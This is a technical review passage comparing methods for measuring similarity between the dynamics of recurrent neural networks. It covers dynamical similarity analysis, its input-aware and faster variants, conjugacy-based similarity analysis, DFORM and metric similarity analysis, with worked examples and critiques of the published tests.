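A good sentiment classifier should give a high value for "superb", a low one for "awful" and a value near zero for "the". The score for a given θ adds the outputs for 14 positive words, subtracts the outputs for 12 negative words, and subtracts the absolute values of the outputs for 18 neutral words.

The score rose noisily across the embedding space toward the most accurate setting and was highest near it. This fits the earlier account of sentiment networks as integrators, since a better integrator would adjust its state more suitably for each word. The test leaves out context, as Cotler and colleagues point out, so it can't show whether the better settings also handle phrases such as "not terrible".

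The score has two weaknesses as a measure of how well the network understands words. Doubling every output doubles a positive score without changing any classification, so a high score may partly reflect more extreme outputs. The formula also uses the same h* for every θ, although a state that is fixed at one θ will usually drift at another. Suppose the drift adds a small positive amount d to every output, and the neutral words would otherwise give exactly zero. The score then changes by 14d − 12d − 18d = −16d, so it penalises settings at which h* drifts, regardless of how the network handles words there. Subtracting the output for an input of zero would correct for the drift, and dividing by the typical size of the outputs would correct for scale.

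## Dynamical similarity analysis and its extensions

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues published in the same year as DYNAMO, compares two networks using only recordings of their hidden states, whereas DYNAMO requires training a network first. DSA fits a linear rule to each network's activity, then measures how different the two rules remain after aligning them as closely as possible.

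### Making nonlinear activity linear

Linear rules are easy to compare, but trained networks are nonlinear. Linearising a network around a fixed point describes only the states near that point. DSA instead relies on an idea that the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed in 1931, which is to follow functions of the state as well as the state itself. Take a system with two numbers, p and q:

p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t),  q(t+1) = 0.5 q(t) + p(t)².

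The square makes this rule nonlinear. Now keep track of a third number, s = p². Since p shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, s shrinks to 0.81 of its value, and the system becomes

p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t),  s(t+1) = 0.81 s(t),  q(t+1) = 0.5 q(t) + s(t).

All three equations are linear and exact. Most systems need infinitely many extra functions for an exact linear description. The Koopman operator is the linear rule that advances all of these functions by one step. Its eigenfunctions are the functions it only multiplies by a constant, such as p and s here. *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (2018) explains that eigenfunctions provide coordinates in which the operator is finite-dimensional.

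For a trained network, nobody knows in advance which functions to add. DSA uses the network's own past states, a technique called delay embedding. Suppose we record one unit whose activity follows a wave with a period of eight steps: 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71. When the unit is at 0, its next value could be 0.71 or −0.71, so no rule can predict it from the current value alone. The previous value settles the matter, because

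h(t+1) = 1.41 h(t) − h(t−1)

at every step. One delay has turned an unpredictable recording into a linear system. Delays can also make up for units that nobody recorded. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows that enough delayed copies of a partial recording can reconstruct the full system.

### From recordings to a map

DSA compares two networks in five steps.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states at equal time intervals.
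2. Join each hidden state to several earlier ones, making one long vector for each moment.
3. Find the r directions in which these long vectors vary most. Keep only the coordinates along those directions, and rescale them to equal variance. The number r is the rank.
4. Fit the r × r matrix A that best predicts the next vector of coordinates from the current one, v(t+1) ≈ A v(t).
5. Align the two networks' matrices, A₁ and A₂, and measure the remaining mismatch:

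d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖.

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. C ranges over orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the coordinates without stretching them. C appears twice because the input and output of A₂ are both states. If we write the second network's states in new coordinates w = Cv, we update w by converting it back to v with Cᵀ, applying A₂, and converting the result to the new coordinates with C.

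Although the comparison allows only rotations and reflections, the rescaling in step 3 lets it account for other linear mixing of units too. If two recordings differ only by an invertible linear mixing of units, and step 3 discards nothing, their rescaled coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection. But rescaling also gives directions with hardly any activity the same weight as directions with a lot, so the choice of r matters.

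No formula gives the best C, so Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent, which levels off after about 200 steps. If the search stops at a poor alignment, it always overestimates the distance.

If each of the three one-unit networks starts from a nonzero state and receives no input, the fitted operator is a single number, which is 1 for A and B and 0.9 for C. The distance is 0 between A and B, and 0.1 from either of them to C. MDS would place A and B at the same point and C a short distance away. It turns the table of distances for a larger population into a map in the same way.

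DSA also has an angular version, which measures the angle between the aligned operators on a scale from 0 to π. This version ignores an operator's overall size, so it would give A and C a distance of zero, even though only A keeps its total. The Frobenius version is therefore needed for a population in which memories fade at different rates.

Ostrow and colleagues interpret the DSA distance as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate, but Godara and colleagues have proved that it can indicate conjugacy incorrectly.

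### Similar dynamics with different shapes

A small test by Ostrow and colleagues showed that DSA needs both the delays and the linear rule. They compared a GRU with a vanilla network, both trained to produce sine waves. Only DSA with delays rated the two networks as highly similar. DSA without delays did not, and neither did Procrustes distance, with or without delays.

A larger test used 240 networks of 50 units, trained on the 3-bit task, with the same four architectures and two activation functions as Maheswaranathan and colleagues. All the networks received the same 64 input sequences, and every pair was compared by both Procrustes distance and DSA distance. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function on the Procrustes map, but mixed together on the DSA map, at distances close to zero. A linear classifier could identify a network's architecture accurately from the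 Procrustes distances, but did little better than chance with the DSA distances.

The small DSA distances agree with the earlier comparison of fixed points, but they don't establish that the networks share eight stable points. Between pulses, a network that has settled at one corner of the cube stays there. A linear operator can reproduce this by leaving the state unchanged in three directions, but the same operator would also describe a network that can store any value between the corners. The population also contained no network known to solve the task in another way, so the small distances could mean either that the dynamics match or that DSA misses the differences.

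The ring attractor provides a more controlled test. It is a closed loop of stable states that neuroscientists use to model how animals track the direction they are facing. In the simulated network, a bump of activity travels around a ring of 100 to 250 neurons. Ostrow and colleagues passed the recorded activity through increasingly steep S-shaped curves, which bent the ring into more dimensions but kept it a closed loop. The angular DSA distance from the least deformed version stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while Procrustes distance grew.

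### Different dynamics with similar shapes

The three noisy decision systems described earlier test the opposite case, because their inputs make their average paths indistinguishable even though their mechanisms differ. The one-unit networks A and C can likewise share an average path if C's input also replaces the tenth of its total that C loses at each step. Noise still distinguishes them, because a random disturbance of size 1 remains at 1 in A but falls to 0.35 in C after ten steps.

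Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each kind with random parameters. The three kinds formed separate groups on the DSA map, and a linear classifier identified them almost perfectly from the DSA distances. This is stronger evidence than the 3-bit result, because the correct grouping was known and Procrustes distance failed to recover it.

In *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) made the test harder by adjusting the noise as well as the inputs, so that the systems also had the same spread of states at every moment. DSA still distinguished them with well-chosen delays and rank, but could fail with other settings. It also failed to distinguish systems that differed in noise level. Their own measure, which compares average paths and the correlations between states at different times, separated the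 three systems. Whether a measure should respond to noise depends on the question being asked. Two integrators with different amounts of noise could reasonably count as running the same algorithm, though one would be less reliable.

Ostrow and colleagues also cut the ring attractor open into a line and then gradually closed it again. The DSA distance from the open line stayed near zero until the ring was about 90% closed, then jumped to almost π/2. The jump came slightly before the topology changed from a line to a ring, which they had expected because the simulations were noisy. DSA seems to detect when the network starts to behave like a ring, which in a noisy system happens before the ring is complete.

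Training is a dynamical process in which each pass through the data is a time step. Ostrow and colleagues therefore tested whether DSA could identify the rule that adjusts a network's weights. The first dataset contained 21 summary statistics of convolutional networks, recorded during training under four learning rules. A linear classifier identified the rule from DSA distances with 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier in the study that produced the data. Each item in the DSA test pooled a random subset of training runs, which may have made the task easier.

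The second dataset came from small three-layer networks trained by gradient descent, Hebbian learning or one of two versions of feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through random weights. Accuracy was 89% when the two versions counted as one rule. Accuracy fell to 81% on the first dataset and 80% on the second when averaged over a wide range of DSA settings, so the result did not depend on choosing particular ones.

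### Networks that learn a task in parts

Guilhot and colleagues applied DSA to the compound task described earlier, where neither CKA nor Procrustes distance had ranked the networks in the expected order. They pretrained some networks on one or more of the task's three components, then froze all their weights except the input weights. A network pretrained on only some of the components therefore had to learn the compound task using the recurrent dynamics it already had.

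Across 72 networks per training condition, DSA recovered the expected order of similarity to reference networks that had learned the compound task freely. Networks pretrained on all the parts were closest, followed by those pretrained on some parts and then by untrained networks. DSA also distinguished complete, partial and absent overlap in training tasks, but among networks with partial overlap, those that shared a larger fraction of their tasks were no more similar.

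Guilhot and colleagues also checked whether networks with similar dynamics performed similarly. Across 3,456 pairs, a larger DSA distance was weakly associated with a larger gap in accuracy (R² = 0.12), a relationship that neither of the other measures showed. Accuracy is a crude measure of behaviour, though, since two networks can both score 80% while making different mistakes.

The same test gave a puzzling result for Mamba, a recent architecture that carries a hidden state from step to step and passes it through further layers. Most Mamba networks, including the untrained ones, were about equally close to the reference networks. The exceptions were the networks with only their input weights trained. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba's hidden state starts out rich enough for this simple task, so training mostly changes the layers that read it. If they are right, a trained and an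 untrained network can have nearly the same hidden-state dynamics even though only the trained one performs the task. DSA doesn't include the readout, so it can't detect that difference.

### Separating a network from its inputs

DSA fits a rule that predicts the next state from earlier states alone, so when inputs drive a network, the rule mixes the input pattern with the network's own dynamics. If network A receives five inputs of 1, its states are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the best single multiplier for predicting each state from the one before is 1.33. If A instead receives the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, its states are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the best multiplier is 0. The distance between these two runs of the same network is therefore 1.33, whereas the distance between A and C is only about 0.05 when both receive five inputs of 1. More delays can help by capturing regularities in the input,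 but those regularities then become part of the fitted rule.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, fit two operators instead of one:

v(t+1) ≈ A v(t) + B u(t),

where u is the input, A describes the network's internal dynamics and B describes how inputs enter the state. For network A, both input sequences now give the correct values, 1 and 1.

InputDSA compares two networks by building the matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …) for each. Its columns give the effect of a single input pulse on the state immediately, one step later, two steps later and so on. For the one-unit network A, the first three columns are 1, 1, 1, and for network C they are 1, 0.9, 0.81. The distance is the smallest mismatch between C K₁ and K₂ over orthogonal matrices C. Because the alignment matrix C now appears only once, a standard formula gives the best alignment without gradient descent. The same alignment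 yields separate scores for the internal operators and the input operators.

This comparison is sensitive to scale. If we apply it directly to the one-unit networks' weights, A is 1.73 from B, whose columns are 2, 2, 2, but only 0.21 from C. The hidden states need a common scale before such a distance can indicate that two networks share an algorithm.

#### Tests on systems with known answers

Huang and colleagues combined two internal operators with two input operators to make four systems. Each had 20 dimensions, of which they recorded only two. An input can reach unrecorded units first and affect the recorded ones later, which distorts the estimate of B. Their fitting method, subspace identification, addresses this by using past inputs and recordings to infer the hidden part of the state.

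The table shows how well three methods grouped the systems in one example run. A silhouette score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

| Method | Grouping by internal dynamics | Grouping by effect of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original DSA | 0.60 | Not available |
| Two operators, simple fit | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Two operators, subspace fit | 0.94 | 0.83 |

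The subspace fit also gave the best separation consistently across 100 random seeds.

Researchers often don't know a network's true inputs, particularly in the brain, and have to use substitutes such as the animal's movements. Huang and colleagues tried this with networks trained to control a simulated arm, and found that distances between internal dynamics changed little when they replaced the true inputs with other task variables, or even with random numbers. Knowing the inputs therefore hardly mattered for comparing internal dynamics in this task, although comparisons of input effects did depend on a good substitute.

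#### Agents and animals

In one application, 15 recurrent networks were trained by reinforcement learning to steer an artificial fly towards the source of an odour. Huang and colleagues compared the five best networks, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, with the five worst, which never succeeded. The best networks responded to inputs more similarly to one another than the worst did, but the internal dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly. The original DSA does not score inputs separately, so it could not have shown that the difference lay in how the networks responded to them.

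These agents are also hard for the method to analyse because a fly's movements determine what it smells next, so its inputs depend partly on its own hidden state. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of internal dynamics and input can be impossible to separate when the input is a linear function of the state. Successful flies also meet the odour in more similar circumstances, which could make their fitted input operators look more alike than they are.

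In *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, Mai and Clarke (2026) report a similar pattern for 100 networks with fixed recurrent weights that controlled simulated walkers and swimmers. In the swimming task, the ten best networks resembled one another more than the ten worst did. But the subspace fit was unstable on these networks, giving distances above a million, so Mai and Clarke had to use the simpler fit. Each network was also trained only once, so some may have failed through bad luck in training.

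The other application used brain recordings from rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more. An earlier study of the same data had estimated when the rat decided in each trial. Huang and colleagues found that after this moment, the inputs' ability to move the neural state fell by a median of 48%, while internal activity lasted longer. This supports the earlier study's interpretation that the brain first gathers evidence and then largely ignores it. However, they used click counts as the inputs rather than the signals that reached the recorded brain areas.

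### Faster alignment

The search for C takes much of DSA's computing time because the original method restores exact orthogonality after every step. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) tried three alternatives. One penalizes departures from orthogonality during the search and corrects C at the end. Another moves C only along the curved surface that the orthogonal matrices form. The third, the landing algorithm, takes ordinary steps that gradually pull C back to that surface. All three versions of fastDSA also choose the rank automatically by estimating which directions of activity stand out from noise.

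In repeats of the two ring-attractor experiments, fastDSA reached the same conclusions as DSA and ran about 15 times faster. (Behrad and colleagues put the gain for the deformed ring at 150 times in their discussion, which conflicts with their own results.)

The matrices in each test pair were identical except for a rotation or reflection, so the true distance was zero. The landing algorithm returned a distance below 0.001 more often than the original DSA. The other two versions became unreliable as the matrices grew, and the one that stays on the surface eventually became slower than DSA. So some nonzero DSA distances come from a failed search rather than a difference between the networks. However, the test matrices were all symmetric, and a symmetric operator can't produce a rotation or an oscillation. Operators fitted to real networks may be harder to align.

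An even faster approach skips the alignment and compares only the operators' eigenvalues. Behrad and colleagues argue that this loses information, and they built two systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors to show it. FastDSA separated the two systems, while the eigenvalue method did so poorly. However, rotating the first system by 45 degrees makes its linear part identical to the second's, and DSA is meant to ignore rotations. The separation must therefore come from the systems' small nonlinear terms or from the particular states the simulations visited. Near their shared stable point, both systems settle at the same two rates, so a researcher looking for a shared algorithm might prefer the eigenvalue method.

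### Pairwise distances and DYNAMO

A single DSA comparison took Ostrow and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few minutes on one graphics processor. At 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs among 240 networks would take ten days, and comparing the 4.1 million pairs among 2,880 networks would take nearly four years. A 15-fold gain in speed would shorten the larger job to about three months. InputDSA saves more time, because aligning two networks takes almost no time once their operators have been fitted. Fitting the operators took about a minute on a laptop for a recording with 50 dimensions and 10,000 time steps, so 2,880 such fits would take about two days. DYNAMO's advantage in avoiding pairwise comparisons is therefore smaller than it was in 2023.

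DSA's alignment also has much less freedom than DYNAMO's state maps. At rank 100, its orthogonal matrix has 4,950 adjustable numbers, whereas a linear state map for Cotler and colleagues' recurrent networks has 131,072. This makes it harder for the alignment to produce a false match. But DSA depends on how well a linear rule describes the activity, which in turn depends on DSA's settings. Ostrow and colleagues used different settings in almost every experiment.

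| Experiment | Delays | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit memory | 75 | 100 |
| Noisy decision systems | 100 | 50 |
| Deformed ring | 10 | 1,000 |
| Line closed into a ring | 10 | 100 |
| Learning rules, convolutional networks | 4 | 45 |
| Learning rules, small networks | 100 | 500 |

Too low a rank discards part of the dynamics, and too high a rank includes noise. A researcher can choose the rank and the delays by how well the fitted rule predicts activity, without knowing which networks belong together. This is more principled than picking the settings that give the clearest clusters, though the settings that predict best may not give the most faithful distances. FastDSA automates only the choice of rank, and Behrad and colleagues list the choice of delays as a remaining limitation. DYNAMO has its own settings, including the size of θ and the weight on the outputs, so the distances from both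 methods depend on the researcher's choices.

DSA's results also depend on the length of a time step. Because the fitted operators only need to have the same rank, DSA can compare a network that reads characters with one that reads words, which DYNAMO can't do. But a memory that keeps 90% of its contents per character keeps only 59% over a five-letter word, so two equally durable memories would receive different eigenvalues. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* proposes a distance that doesn't depend on how often the activity is sampled. *KoopSTD* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of systems that combine fast and slow activity by separating the timescales before comparing the systems.

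Neither DSA nor its faster version produces a network that can perform the task. The fitted operator can forecast hidden states, but it takes no inputs and gives no outputs, so it can't classify a review. InputDSA's model accepts inputs but has no task readout. The spectral-Grassmann metric makes it possible to average several systems, but the result describes average linear dynamics. By contrast, DYNAMO's meta-model at an averaged θ is a classifier, so its accuracy can be tested.

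## Testing whether one network's dynamics map onto another's

DSA searches for the rotation or reflection that best aligns two fitted linear operators, and researchers often treat a small remaining mismatch as evidence of conjugacy. Behrad and colleagues, for example, present their faster version of DSA as a way to estimate topological conjugacy. Godara and colleagues object that an exact match of this kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

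### Conjugate systems that do not match

The operators describe how measurements of the state change from step to step. A measurement is any function of the state, such as x or x². Relabelling the states changes the measurements, and that change is not necessarily a rotation.

Under a constant input of 0.1, the leaky one-unit network C updates its state x to 0.9x + 0.1. Doubling its scale, as in the step from A to B, gives a conjugate network whose state y = 2x updates to 0.9y + 0.2. If we measure the constant 1 and the state, C's operator A₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9), and the rescaled copy's operator A₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.9). The matrix P with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) converts C's measurements into the copy's and satisfies P A₁ = A₂ P exactly. But P isn't orthogonal, because it stretches one direction, and the best orthogonal alignment leaves a mismatch of 0.092. The mismatch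 between C and the integrator A under the same input is only 0.077, so orthogonal alignment would place C closer to an integrator than to its own rescaled copy.

DSA avoids this particular error because it rescales its coordinates to equal variance before aligning them. A curved relabelling is harder to undo because it stretches some regions of the state space more than others. Godara and colleagues show that a relabelling produces an orthogonal change of measurements only if it preserves each region's weight. For instance, if each interval of states is weighted by its length, the relabelling must preserve lengths.

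### Matching systems that are not conjugate

Suppose a researcher runs C without input and measures both x and x². At each step, x shrinks to 0.9 of its value and x² to 0.81. A network with two independent units, one that keeps 0.9 of its state at each step and one that keeps 0.81, has the same operator. The distance between the two systems is therefore zero, but they are not conjugate, because C's states form a line and the other network's states form a plane.

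The match is wrong because it ignores how the measurements are related. In the first system, the second measurement is the square of the first. Any genuine relabelling preserves this relation, however it changes x, but an orthogonal matrix can break it.

Godara and colleagues give a stronger example, in which the operators are exact and infinite-dimensional. In one system, a state is a sequence of 0s and 1s that runs forever in both directions, plus one extra bit. Each step shifts the sequence by one place (a Bernoulli shift) and leaves the bit unchanged. The other system is the same except that its sequences use three symbols. After one step, a measurement of the symbol at position 5 gives the symbol that was at position 6, so the operator moves measurements one place at a time along endless chains. Both systems have infinitely many such chains, which can be paired off, and the infinite-dimensional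 counterpart of a rotation turns one operator into the other.

The systems differ in their periodic points, the states that return to themselves after a given number of steps. A word of n symbols determines a sequence that repeats every n steps, so the first system has 2 × 2ⁿ states that return after n steps and the second has 2 × 3ⁿ. For n = 3 the counts are 16 and 54. A conjugacy would pair these states one to one, so the two systems are not conjugate.

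This proves that a DSA distance of zero doesn't guarantee conjugacy, even with perfect data. It doesn't show how often training produces pairs of networks that have zero distance but aren't conjugate, and Godara and colleagues don't test trained networks.

### Allowing only matches that come from a relabelling

Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), searches over relabellings of states instead of over matrices. Let u(x) be the list of measurements on the first system and v(y) the list on the second.

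1. Fit an operator to each system, so that u(f(x)) ≈ A₁u(x) and v(g(y)) ≈ A₂v(y). The lists may have different lengths.
2. Choose a family of candidate relabellings Φ_a, each with an inverse, where a stands for one or more adjustable numbers.
3. For each candidate, work out how it changes the measurements, by finding the matrix P_a that minimises Σᵢ ‖v(Φ_a(xᵢ)) − P u(xᵢ)‖² over sample states xᵢ.
4. Check whether that matrix makes the operators agree, and keep the best candidate:

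d_CSA = min over a of ‖P_a A₁ − A₂ P_a‖ / ‖P_a‖.

For C and its doubled copy, the family Φ_a(x) = ax includes the correct map. The distance is zero at a = 2, so the search returns the relabelling as well as the score.

The third step differs from DSA because P_a must come from a relabelling and can't be chosen freely. Godara and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, P_a approaches the best description of the relabelling's effect that the chosen measurements allow.

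### Tests with known relabellings

The first tests used the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), which settles to a single value at k = 2 and is chaotic at k = 4. Godara and colleagues took ten values of k and computed the distance between every pair under each method. They then changed how they described one member of each pair, without changing its dynamics, and checked whether the pattern of distances remained.

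In one test, the states on one side were relabelled with Φ_a(x) = x + a sin(πx). As a rose to 0.3, CSA's distances stayed closely correlated with its distances before relabelling, while DSA's correlation fell below 0.5. CSA also recovered the value of a. In another test, the states were unchanged, but one side was measured with sine and cosine waves and the other with polynomials. The correlation with the reference distances was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

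Each method had its own reference distances, so these correlations measure consistency. A method could be consistent and still place the wrong systems close together.

DSA normally builds its measurements from delays, so Godara and colleagues also ran a test on delayed recordings of a system that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards ½ at each step. They compared this system with copies relabelled by increasingly strong ripples. The CSA distance stayed nearly flat, never exceeding about 0.08. The DSA distance, which they divided by the square root of the rank for plotting, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Because the two scales differ, the change in each distance as the ripples strengthened is more informative than its size.

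If the original system keeps a fraction r of its distance from ½ at each step, delays of its state show only the eigenvalues 1 and r. Delays of the rippled copy also show r³, r⁵ and so on. Rotations can't change eigenvalues, so no rotation can make the two operators match, even though the dynamics are the same.

CSA had a large advantage in all these tests because Godara and colleagues gave it a family of relabellings that contained the true one. They also specified which measurements each operator was based on, and in the delay test CSA used the systems' exact update rules. They present the tests as a way to isolate the mathematical problem and don't offer CSA as a finished tool. Nobody knows a suitable family for two trained networks with 256 units each. Godara and colleagues suggest using invertible neural networks to supply one, but they haven't tried it.

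### Replies open to a user of DSA

A researcher may not want to test for conjugacy. DSA gives a distance of 0.171 between a network that keeps 0.9 of its state and one that keeps 0.729. The two are conjugate without input, but anyone studying memory may want to tell them apart. Godara and colleagues accept that two systems can be similar in weaker ways, for example in how well a fixed set of delays predicts them, but object to calling that similarity conjugacy.

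The objection that DSA misses real matches is also weaker when each system's own data determine how much weight each region of its states gets. If two networks receive the same inputs and a relabelling Φ connects their states, Φ maps one network's cloud of states onto the other's, and every region keeps its weight. With a complete set of measurements, rescaled to be uncorrelated and of equal variance, even a strongly curved Φ then produces an orthogonal change. Godara and colleagues left this rescaling out of their delay test. However, DSA always works with a finite set of measurements, so errors like the missing eigenvalues would remain.

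Rotations also have a practical advantage. Chen and colleagues, who favour more flexible maps, point out that rotations preserve distances and angles and usually leave only one best alignment. Arbitrary linear maps allow many. For example, the hand-built memory unit without input, h → tanh(2h), has stable points at ±0.957, and a copy at twice the scale has them at ±1.914. Near zero both rules double the state, so multiplying by 2 and multiplying by 5 match the linear parts equally well. But multiplying by 5 sends the stored memory at 0.957 to 4.79, where the copy has no fixed point.

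Chen and colleagues found the same failure in simulated recurrent networks. Some training runs matched the linear behaviour around zero almost perfectly but had the other fixed points in the wrong places. They argue that aligning linear approximations is not enough for nonlinear systems.

### Learning the relabelling directly

Their own method, DFORM, works directly with the nonlinear rules. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DFORM*, and the 2025 paper extends it. It applies to continuous-time networks, where the rule gives a velocity for every state. We can picture the rule as a field of arrows, each showing which way the state will move and how fast.

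DFORM learns a smooth, invertible map Φ from the states of one network to those of the other. When the first network's state x moves with velocity f(x), its image Φ(x) moves with velocity J(x)f(x), where J(x) is the matrix of Φ's partial derivatives at x. If Φ matches the dynamics perfectly, this velocity points in the same direction as g(Φ(x)), the second network's own velocity at that point. The similarity score is the average cosine of the angle between the two velocities, so it is 1 if they always point the same way and −1 if they always point in opposite directions.

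The 2025 version builds Φ from a linear map followed by a learned flow. The flow moves each state along a velocity field for a fixed time, and running it backwards gives the inverse. Training fits the linear map first and then adds the flow.

By default, DFORM ignores the arrows' lengths, so two leaky networks that forget at different rates count as the same. This makes the criterion looser than conjugacy. It also causes problems for memory networks, because the arrows along an exact line attractor have zero length and therefore no direction, and near one, a drift too slow to matter within a trial counts as much as fast movement. For these networks, Chen and colleagues recommend their version of DFORM that also compares speeds.

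A flexible map can also produce a false match by shrinking one system's paths. When one system had a single fixed point and the other had three, the 2024 version sometimes squeezed all of the first system's paths into the part of the second where the arrows agreed. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a separate score over typical states of each system and keep the lower one.

### DFORM on systems with known answers

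Two continuous-time linear systems are topologically equivalent if they have the same number of growing directions and the same number of shrinking ones (leaving aside directions that do neither). The 2024 paper compared 32-dimensional systems whose counts matched to different degrees.

| Share of eigenvalues with the same sign | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
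| 25% | 0.12 |
| 0% | −0.09 |

The score ranks pairs of systems in the right order, but it has no natural cut-off between equivalent and non-equivalent systems. For 64-unit recurrent networks and rotated copies of themselves, the 2024 version averaged 0.925, although a perfect map existed. Non-equivalent systems can score higher than this. Suppose every displacement shrinks at the same rate in two 64-unit systems, except that a single direction grows in the second. Even without alignment, their average cosine over states spread evenly in all directions is 1 − 2/64, or about 0.97. A high score can therefore occur despite a difference in the one direction that holds a memory.

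The 2025 version did better on rotated networks. It recovered the rotation even with 128 units when Chen and colleagues kept the best of five runs. For two oscillators whose loops have different shapes, a linear map scored 0.904 and a nonlinear map scored 0.971.

They also compared five versions of the two-unit network that Ságodi and colleagues had used to show how easily line attractors break. One was the exact line attractor, two had a single stable point, and two had a pair of stable points. After alignment, versions with the same number of stable points scored almost perfectly with each other and much lower with the versions that had a different number. The line attractor was quite similar to both groups. Strict conjugacy would separate it from all four other versions, so here the graded score agrees better with how the networks behave over a short trial.

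### Memory networks and models of the brain

The 2024 paper applied DFORM to 20 trained networks that had to remember a location on a circle and report it after a rotation set by a context signal. This signal arrived as an input in ten networks and changed the recurrent weights in the other ten. SVCCA clearly separated the two designs, but DFORM rated most of the networks as similar across designs.

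Most of the networks had developed a ring of slow states joining several stable points, though the number of stable points varied. Chen and colleagues conclude that the networks share a mechanism despite these differences. The ring is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the similarity scores are, because this comparison, like DSA's on the 3-bit task, included no network known to work differently.

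An invertible smooth map needs the same number of dimensions on both sides. To work around this, the 2025 paper also matches a large system to a small template by comparing only the first few coordinates after the map. In a constructed 18-dimensional system, this method located a closed loop that was unstable in some directions. Ordinary simulation would never settle on such a loop, but DFORM can find it because it doesn't simulate the system's paths.

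Chen and colleagues then matched 30 models of brain activity to a two-dimensional limit cycle. Each model had 100 units for 100 brain regions and was fitted to functional magnetic resonance imaging scans of one person at rest. Earlier simulations had shown which models contained a stable limit cycle. Those models scored above roughly 0.8, but some models without one also scored high, so a high score suggests that a model may contain a limit cycle but doesn't prove it.

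DFORM has two limits that matter for the networks in DYNAMO's population. It handles inputs that are constant, or constant for a while, but not yet inputs that change continually. It is also slow. The largest comparison, between two 100-dimensional systems, took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, comparing all 28,680 pairs among 240 networks would take more than a year.

### Comparing geometry and dynamics together

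*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) introduced metric similarity analysis (MSA), which is based on the view that conjugacy ignores too much, including how a network stretches and bends its states. This stretching and bending may be part of the computation in some tasks, where the network computes while its state is still changing, long before it reaches an attractor.

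MSA requires inputs that can each be described by a few numbers, such as two angles. At each input and each moment, it computes how the hidden state would move if one of those numbers, or the time, changed slightly. These movements form the columns of a matrix J, and G = JᵀJ gives their squared lengths and the angles between them. Because time is one of the coordinates, G also gives how fast the hidden state moves and in what direction relative to the other movements.

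Both networks receive the same inputs, so their states already correspond, and there is no relabelling to learn. The method compares their matrices G₁ and G₂ by finding the directions in which the two networks' stretching differs most. If λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest ratios of squared length, the distance at that point is

1 − √(λ_min / λ_max),

and MSA averages this over inputs and times. For example, if one network stretches all directions equally and the other stretches one direction three times as much as the rest, the ratios are 9 and 1 and the distance is 0.67. If the second network doubles everything, the distance is zero.

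Rotations and uniform rescaling therefore make no difference, but curved relabellings do. For example, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino bend a flat oscillator onto a bowl-shaped surface, and the resulting system is conjugate to the original but has a different G. Even rescaling a single unit can matter. If each of two ReLU units carries one input variable, tripling the first unit's activity and dividing its readout weight by three produces the distance of 0.67 while leaving every output unchanged. MSA is thus sensitive to some reparameterisations that a comparison of algorithms should ignore.

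Its main test on dynamics used networks that had to remember two angles and repeat them after a delay. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared trained and untrained versions of ordinary recurrent networks and state-space models. The state-space models had two blocks, each with linear dynamics, joined by a nonlinearity.

| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA), closely related to CKA | Geometry | A trained recurrent network was as similar to untrained state-space models as to trained ones |
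| DSA | Dynamics | More sensitive to architecture, but untrained recurrent networks came out most similar to trained state-space models |
| MSA | Both | Similarity varied with both architecture and training |

Untrained networks can't do the task, so the first two results are hard to defend as measures of shared computation. MSA could be separating the architectures because their mechanisms differ or only because their geometries do, and SVCCA has the same ambiguity. In this case, we have some independent reason to suspect that the mechanisms differ, because linear dynamics can't form a ring-shaped attractor and only the recurrent network kept a similar geometry throughout the delay.

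MSA also needs the network's function and a well-described set of inputs. The inputs are easy to describe when they are two angles and harder when they are film reviews, though a researcher could vary a few features of a review and study only those variations.

### How flexible the maps should be

Allowing a wider class of maps finds more real matches but also more false ones. CSA can both miss real matches and find false ones, even though every map it allows is a genuine relabelling.

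The delay test used two systems, one that keeps 0.5 of its distance from ½ at each step and one that keeps 0.8. They are conjugate, because raising the distance to the power 0.32, with suitable scaling, turns the first rule into the second. The rippled relabellings in the test don't include this map, so a CSA search over them would miss the match. Nor can any smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse match the two systems, because such relabellings preserve the eigenvalue at a fixed point. The systems therefore count as the same only if the researcher doesn't require the relabelling and its inverse to be smooth.

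The opposite failure occurs with the integrator A and the leaky network C, which are not conjugate. With no input, and with the constant 1 and the state as measurements, the relabelling Φ_a(x) = ax gives a CSA mismatch of 0.1a/√(1 + a²), which is 0.07 at a = 1 and 0.001 at a = 0.01. The search can therefore bring the distance arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking A's states towards C's fixed point. An early version of DFORM learned to do the same in training. The maps in Godara and colleagues' own tests prevent this shrinking because they keep both ends of an interval in place.

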